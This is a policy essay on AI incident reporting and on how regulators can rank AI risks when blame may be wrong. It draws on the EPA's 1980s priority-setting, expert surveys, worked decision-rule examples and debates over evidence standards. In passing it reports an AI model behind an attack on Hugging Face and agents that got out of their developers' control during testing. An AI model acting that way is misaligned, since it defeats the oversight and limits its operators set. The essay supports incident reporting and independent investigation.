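The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the AI caused them directly or indirectly. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches and ten for deaths. Similar duties will cover AI systems in high-risk uses such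 as hiring and medical devices, but the EU has postponed its rules for these systems until at least December 2027. The Act mainly concerns models that companies have put on the European market, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research.

These duties sensibly require companies to report before the cause is settled, but the companies still do most of the investigating. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether planned repairs would work. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a government agency with access to the system's internals and the power to order changes, though only for the most extreme threats. Two writers quoted by Common Dreams want a federal investigator modelled on the NTSB, and point out that the only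 outsiders known to have examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation and medicine also collect near-misses. In AI, these are the cases the public is least likely to hear about. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but admitted more than 80 to investigators.

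Incident counts can also mislead people when nobody knows how much companies use AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reports that incidents in a database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rose almost 50% between April and October 2025. That database draws on news reports, so it partly measures press attention, as the complaints about Toyotas did. Even a complete list of OpenAI's 80 incidents would not show whether the company was more careless than its rivals. That comparison would require every company to report how many hours its agents ran and how often they got out of control.

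## How can AI risks be ranked when blame may be wrong?

The AI risk with the most reported incidents is not necessarily the one to deal with first. American environmental regulators had much the same problem in the 1980s. Congress had passed one law after another in response to public alarm, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforced each of them separately, and nobody had compared the dangers.

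### The EPA's comparison

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 EPA managers and experts divided the agency's field into 31 problems for a report called *Unfinished Business*. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illness, damage to ecosystems, and losses such as corroded buildings and hazy views, based on the risk that remained with existing controls in place. Morgenstern, who directed the EPA office that published the report, compared the rankings with the agency's own efforts and national polls in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (1987).

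| Problem | Experts' ranking of the risk | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems | Low | Low |
| Pesticides | High | Low | Medium |
| Chemical accidents | High | Low | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were "more closely aligned with public opinion than with our estimated risks". The match with public opinion was imperfect, since the EPA did little about chemical accidents, which both the public and the experts ranked high. Outside scientists reviewed the work for the EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990) and agreed that the agency's spending bore little relation to risk.

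This looks like distortion, because Love Canal had made hazardous waste famous, but it doesn't prove that the alarm took money from indoor air. Congress paid for most of the early Superfund programme with taxes on oil and chemical companies, and it would hardly have imposed those taxes to clear radon, a natural radioactive gas, out of people's basements. According to the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, the EPA's dozen or so laws also left it little freedom to set priorities by risk. Government cleanups may also increase public concern, because people hear more about a danger while the government is cleaning it up.

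Morgenstern added that some risks look small because the agency already spends heavily on them. Factory discharges into rivers are an example, and cutting that budget might bring the risk back. He did not think this applied to hazardous waste, where the risk looked low even without a long history of spending.

The ranking also involved more guesswork than the EPA had expected. The agency had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants and very little on hundreds or thousands of others. Its experts had to guess whether those 30 were the worst or just the first anyone had studied.

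Experts' judgments of chemical risk vary with where they work. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found differences between toxicologists in industry, universities and government. In the British survey *Evaluating chemical risks*, toxicologists in industry viewed chemicals more favourably than academic ones did, and people who read the same summaries of animal studies disagreed considerably about whether the chemicals were toxic. Shifrin's *Not by Risk Alone* described funding the "worst first" as an attempt to translate budget debates into the language of science. Toxicologists have no special authority on value judgments such as whether a case of cancer matters more than a dead river.

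*Unfinished Business* left out how much it would cost to reduce each risk and whether anyone knew how to do it. The 1990 reviewers therefore advised the EPA to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, which may not involve the largest risks.

### A ranking for AI

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. The five risks rated most severe were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Their average scores ranged only from 3.49 to 3.44 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.

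The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at designing weapons, would cause a catastrophe within five years, and a 12.8% chance that false information would. A "catastrophe" could be either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. American regulators value a life saved at over $10 million, and by that measure a million deaths are at least a hundred times worse than a $100 billion loss. Two risks with the same percentage could therefore be very different in size.

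Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that each expert rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, and that specialists tend to give higher odds of disaster than people with a record of accurate forecasting. They also found that the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no track record. When everyone could pick three main worries from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Like the EPA's, the survey did not cover what reducing each risk would cost or which remedies would work.

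### A rule for choosing

A regulator who might be wrong about the cause needs to weigh that possibility along with the harm and the cost:

Net value = (probability that the blame is right × harm the measure would avoid) − cost

When a harm is blamed on the wrong cause, the probability assigned to that cause is too high. Overestimating the size of the harm makes the estimate of avoidable harm too high. So does blaming the wrong mechanism or actor, because a measure aimed at the wrong one will prevent very little even if the technology is responsible.

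Suppose a regulator has $40 million. Risk A is a much-reported harm, such as voice-cloning scams, and risk B is a rare disaster, such as an AI agent shutting down a power grid. The numbers below are invented and, except for the probabilities, are in millions of dollars.

| | Probability that the blame is right | Avoidable harm | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A, on the evidence | 0.3 | 100 | 20 | 10 |
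| Risk A, as people see it after heavy publicity | 0.9 | 100 | 20 | 70 |
| Risk B | 0.05 | 2,000 | 40 | 60 |

The money covers only one of the two measures. On the evidence, the regulator should choose B. If publicity raises the believed probability for A to 0.9, A seems to be worth 70 and the regulator chooses it. The publicity hasn't changed what A can do, so the public gets 10 instead of the 60 it could have had from B, a loss of 50.

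Suppose a study costing 5, paid for from another budget, would bring the estimate for A back to 0.3. If it arrives before the regulator commits the money, the result is 60 − 5 = 55, which is 45 better than choosing A. If it arrives late, the 5 is wasted. Before subtracting the study's cost, the gain from a timely study is 50, so the study is worth funding if it has more than a 10% chance of arriving in time. If there is an even chance that the publicity is right and A deserves 0.9, the study needs more than a 20% chance of arriving in time. Nobody knows the true share of false alarms, but the study costs so little compared with the possible loss that it would be worth funding over a wide range of guesses.

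The study is valuable only because it could change the decision. A study that lowered A from 0.3 to 0.2 might be excellent science, but the regulator would still choose B.

#### When the rare risk is a guess

The 0.05 estimate for risk B is much less reliable than the 0.3 for risk A, because nobody has a record of such disasters to base it on. The choice between the two risks depends heavily on the 0.05.

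| Probability for B | Net value of B | Better choice on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −38 | A |
| 0.01 | −20 | A |
| 0.025 | 10 | Tie |
| 0.05 | 60 | B |
| 0.10 | 160 | B |

Publicity had to triple A's probability to add 60 to its apparent value. Raising B's probability from 0.05 to 0.08 also adds 60, and hardly anyone could show that 0.08 was an exaggeration. People who warn of disasters can therefore distort a ranking with a much smaller error than people who warn of common harms.

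Narayanan and Kapoor, who reviewed the election deepfakes of 2024, conclude that estimating the probability of disaster from highly capable AI is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check the estimate against. But a regulator who refuses to estimate still has to choose how to spend the $40 million. Choosing A amounts to assuming that B's probability is below 2.5%, and it is better to state that assumption so that others can dispute it.

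Studying B can also be worthwhile. Suppose B's probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, which averages 0.05. Without more information, the regulator chooses B, for an expected 60. A regulator who knew the true probability would choose B for 140 if it was 0.09 and A for 10 if it was 0.01, for an average of 75. The information is therefore worth up to 15, but studies may be unable to distinguish 0.01 from 0.09 before the disaster happens.

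### Getting evidence sooner

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) call for faster research. Scientists often have to show that a technology causes harm before anyone will test a remedy. Orben and Matias would have researchers study the harm and test remedies at the same time, as soon as there is "minimum viable evidence". According to the University of Cambridge, panels of experts, members of the public or affected communities could set that threshold. The threshold would fall if a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret.

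The decision rule suggests setting the threshold where a measure breaks even, which is when the probability equals its cost divided by the harm it would avoid. That is 20% for A and 2% for B, so demanding the same proof for both would be a mistake. Lowering the threshold for secretive companies would also take away the advantage the lead industry had when it controlled the research on petrol. But secrecy isn't proof of harm, so it is a better reason for testing a remedy than for banning a product.

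Orben and Matias also propose registries where the public can report harms. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes their idea for a list of possible harms. Harms would move up, down or off the list as evidence came in, so that scientists would know what to study and designers could start on solutions early. Complaints about runaway Toyotas rose with the publicity, and reports to a registry would too. The number of reports is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is a poor measure of the size of the harm. The list could also start its own cascade unless its keepers announced removals as prominently as additions.

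Registered reports can make a single study more trustworthy, but they may not settle the question. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) notes that surveys often link social media to harm, while experiments tend to find small, conflicting or no effects. Reviewers who put more trust in the experiments often argue that people worry too much.

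Reviewers also differ in what they read. Three influential American reports on social media and teenagers from 2023 and 2024 had less than 1% of their sources in common, according to *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026). The Surgeon General's office wanted tighter limits on children's access, while the National Academies warned against going beyond the data. Panels could publish their rules for choosing studies before they start reading, a method borrowed from registered reports.

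Researchers can do little of this without data, and AI companies hold most of the important data about their models. Legal rights of access, like those in the EU's Digital Services Act, would help, but regulators would still need staff who can understand what they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) discusses the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply.

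### Acting before the evidence is in

Even fast research may come too late, because an established technology is hard to control. Orben's cycle of panics draws on David Collingridge for this point, but his dilemma has another half: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome and favoured governance that adapts to new evidence.

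*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) offers two approaches, one of which is to study possible futures in advance, as philosophers did when they debated whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. That example is not very encouraging, because the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg faced no such choice.

The other option is to keep the rules flexible, most simply by giving a law a review date. The EPA lacked this flexibility in the 1980s and could not easily change course even after its own experts had told it where the risks were. But when the review comes, supporters can find a reason to keep almost any law unless legislators wrote down at the start what result would count as failure. A review date also encourages companies to put off expensive changes and lobby in the meantime.

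Starting with measures that are easy to reverse has a clearer benefit. Suppose the regulator can split the $20 million for risk A into a $4 million trial, which shows whether the blame is right, and a $16 million full programme, which it runs only if the trial succeeds. The expected value in millions is 0.3 × (100 − 16) − 4, or about $21 million, which is about twice the expected value of committing the full $20 million at once. The vaccine adviser who suggested storing the swine flu vaccine in 1976 was proposing a similar option.

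A trial is much less helpful if the harm can't be undone. Thierer prefers resilience to precaution, meaning that people should be free to experiment, cope with what goes wrong and learn from it, without regulators restricting a technology in advance. This works reasonably well for scams, embarrassing photographs and most of the other harms he was writing about in 2013. People can learn to distrust cloned voices, but the lessons of an engineered pandemic would come too late to prevent it. Precaution can also do irreversible harm, as the delay to food irradiation probably did. It therefore makes sense to ask in each case whether wrongly allowing a technology or wrongly restricting it would be harder to put right.

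Some rules do little damage even if the blame is wrong. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) separate rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about the process they must follow, such as registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They argue that weak evidence may be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to pass process rules, because those rules produce evidence. Of the 15 such measures they list, Britain, Canada and the United States each had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government institute to study AI. California has since begun requiring reports of serious incidents.

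Registration paperwork takes up the time of specialists, who are scarce, and small companies have fewer of them, so Casper and colleagues somewhat understate the cost when they call it "practically negligible" beside the risks of AI. They make a better case for written records. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since the documents can turn up in court. Without a duty to record risks, a company may therefore avoid investigating them properly.

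#### A separate budget for rare disasters

Rare disasters leave few incidents to learn from. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say this record helped engineers discount the warnings. If each flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of destruction, the chance of nine safe flights in a row would still have been about 69%. A regulator who ranked risks by past incidents would have put the shuttle near the bottom.

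One remedy is to reserve money for rare, very large risks so that they don't have to compete for funding with whatever is in the news. In the example, a reserved $40 million would have gone to B regardless of newspaper complaints about A. The drawback is that the budget stays protected even if new evidence undermines the assumptions behind it. Morgenstern noticed that established programmes acquire employees and outside supporters who defend them, and people paid to prevent a disaster have little reason to lower their estimate of the risk.

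Such a budget therefore needs review dates even more than ordinary budgets. Since the reviewers can't wait for disasters, they would have to look at more frequent evidence, such as near-misses and tests of whether models can carry out the separate steps of an attack and whether safeguards hold when testers try to break them. If models kept failing at a necessary step over several years of tests, the estimate should fall and some of the money should go elsewhere.

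### Who gains from waiting

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic AI risk, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. He then asked experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they wrote, defines evidence more broadly to include "not just observed harms but also prediction and analysis" based on technical methods and historical experience.

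Casper and colleagues think that calls for evidence can serve companies that want to avoid regulation. They ask readers to guess the subjects of three unattributed quotations. One is from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and another is from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing the California bill. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to believe that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

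This striking resemblance does not prove bad faith. The tobacco companies were dishonest because they already had the evidence they were asking for, but someone without such evidence can use the same words sincerely. Green's "always" is also too strong, since doubts about the evidence on saccharin and on Russian posts turned out to be reasonable.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that highly committal AI policy should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. But Casper and colleagues also accept that weak evidence can justify postponing bans, so the two groups' views are closer than this criticism suggests.

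A fair test of people who ask for more evidence is whether they support the measures that would produce it. Bommasani and colleagues called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, but they did not specify what regulators should do about any of these.
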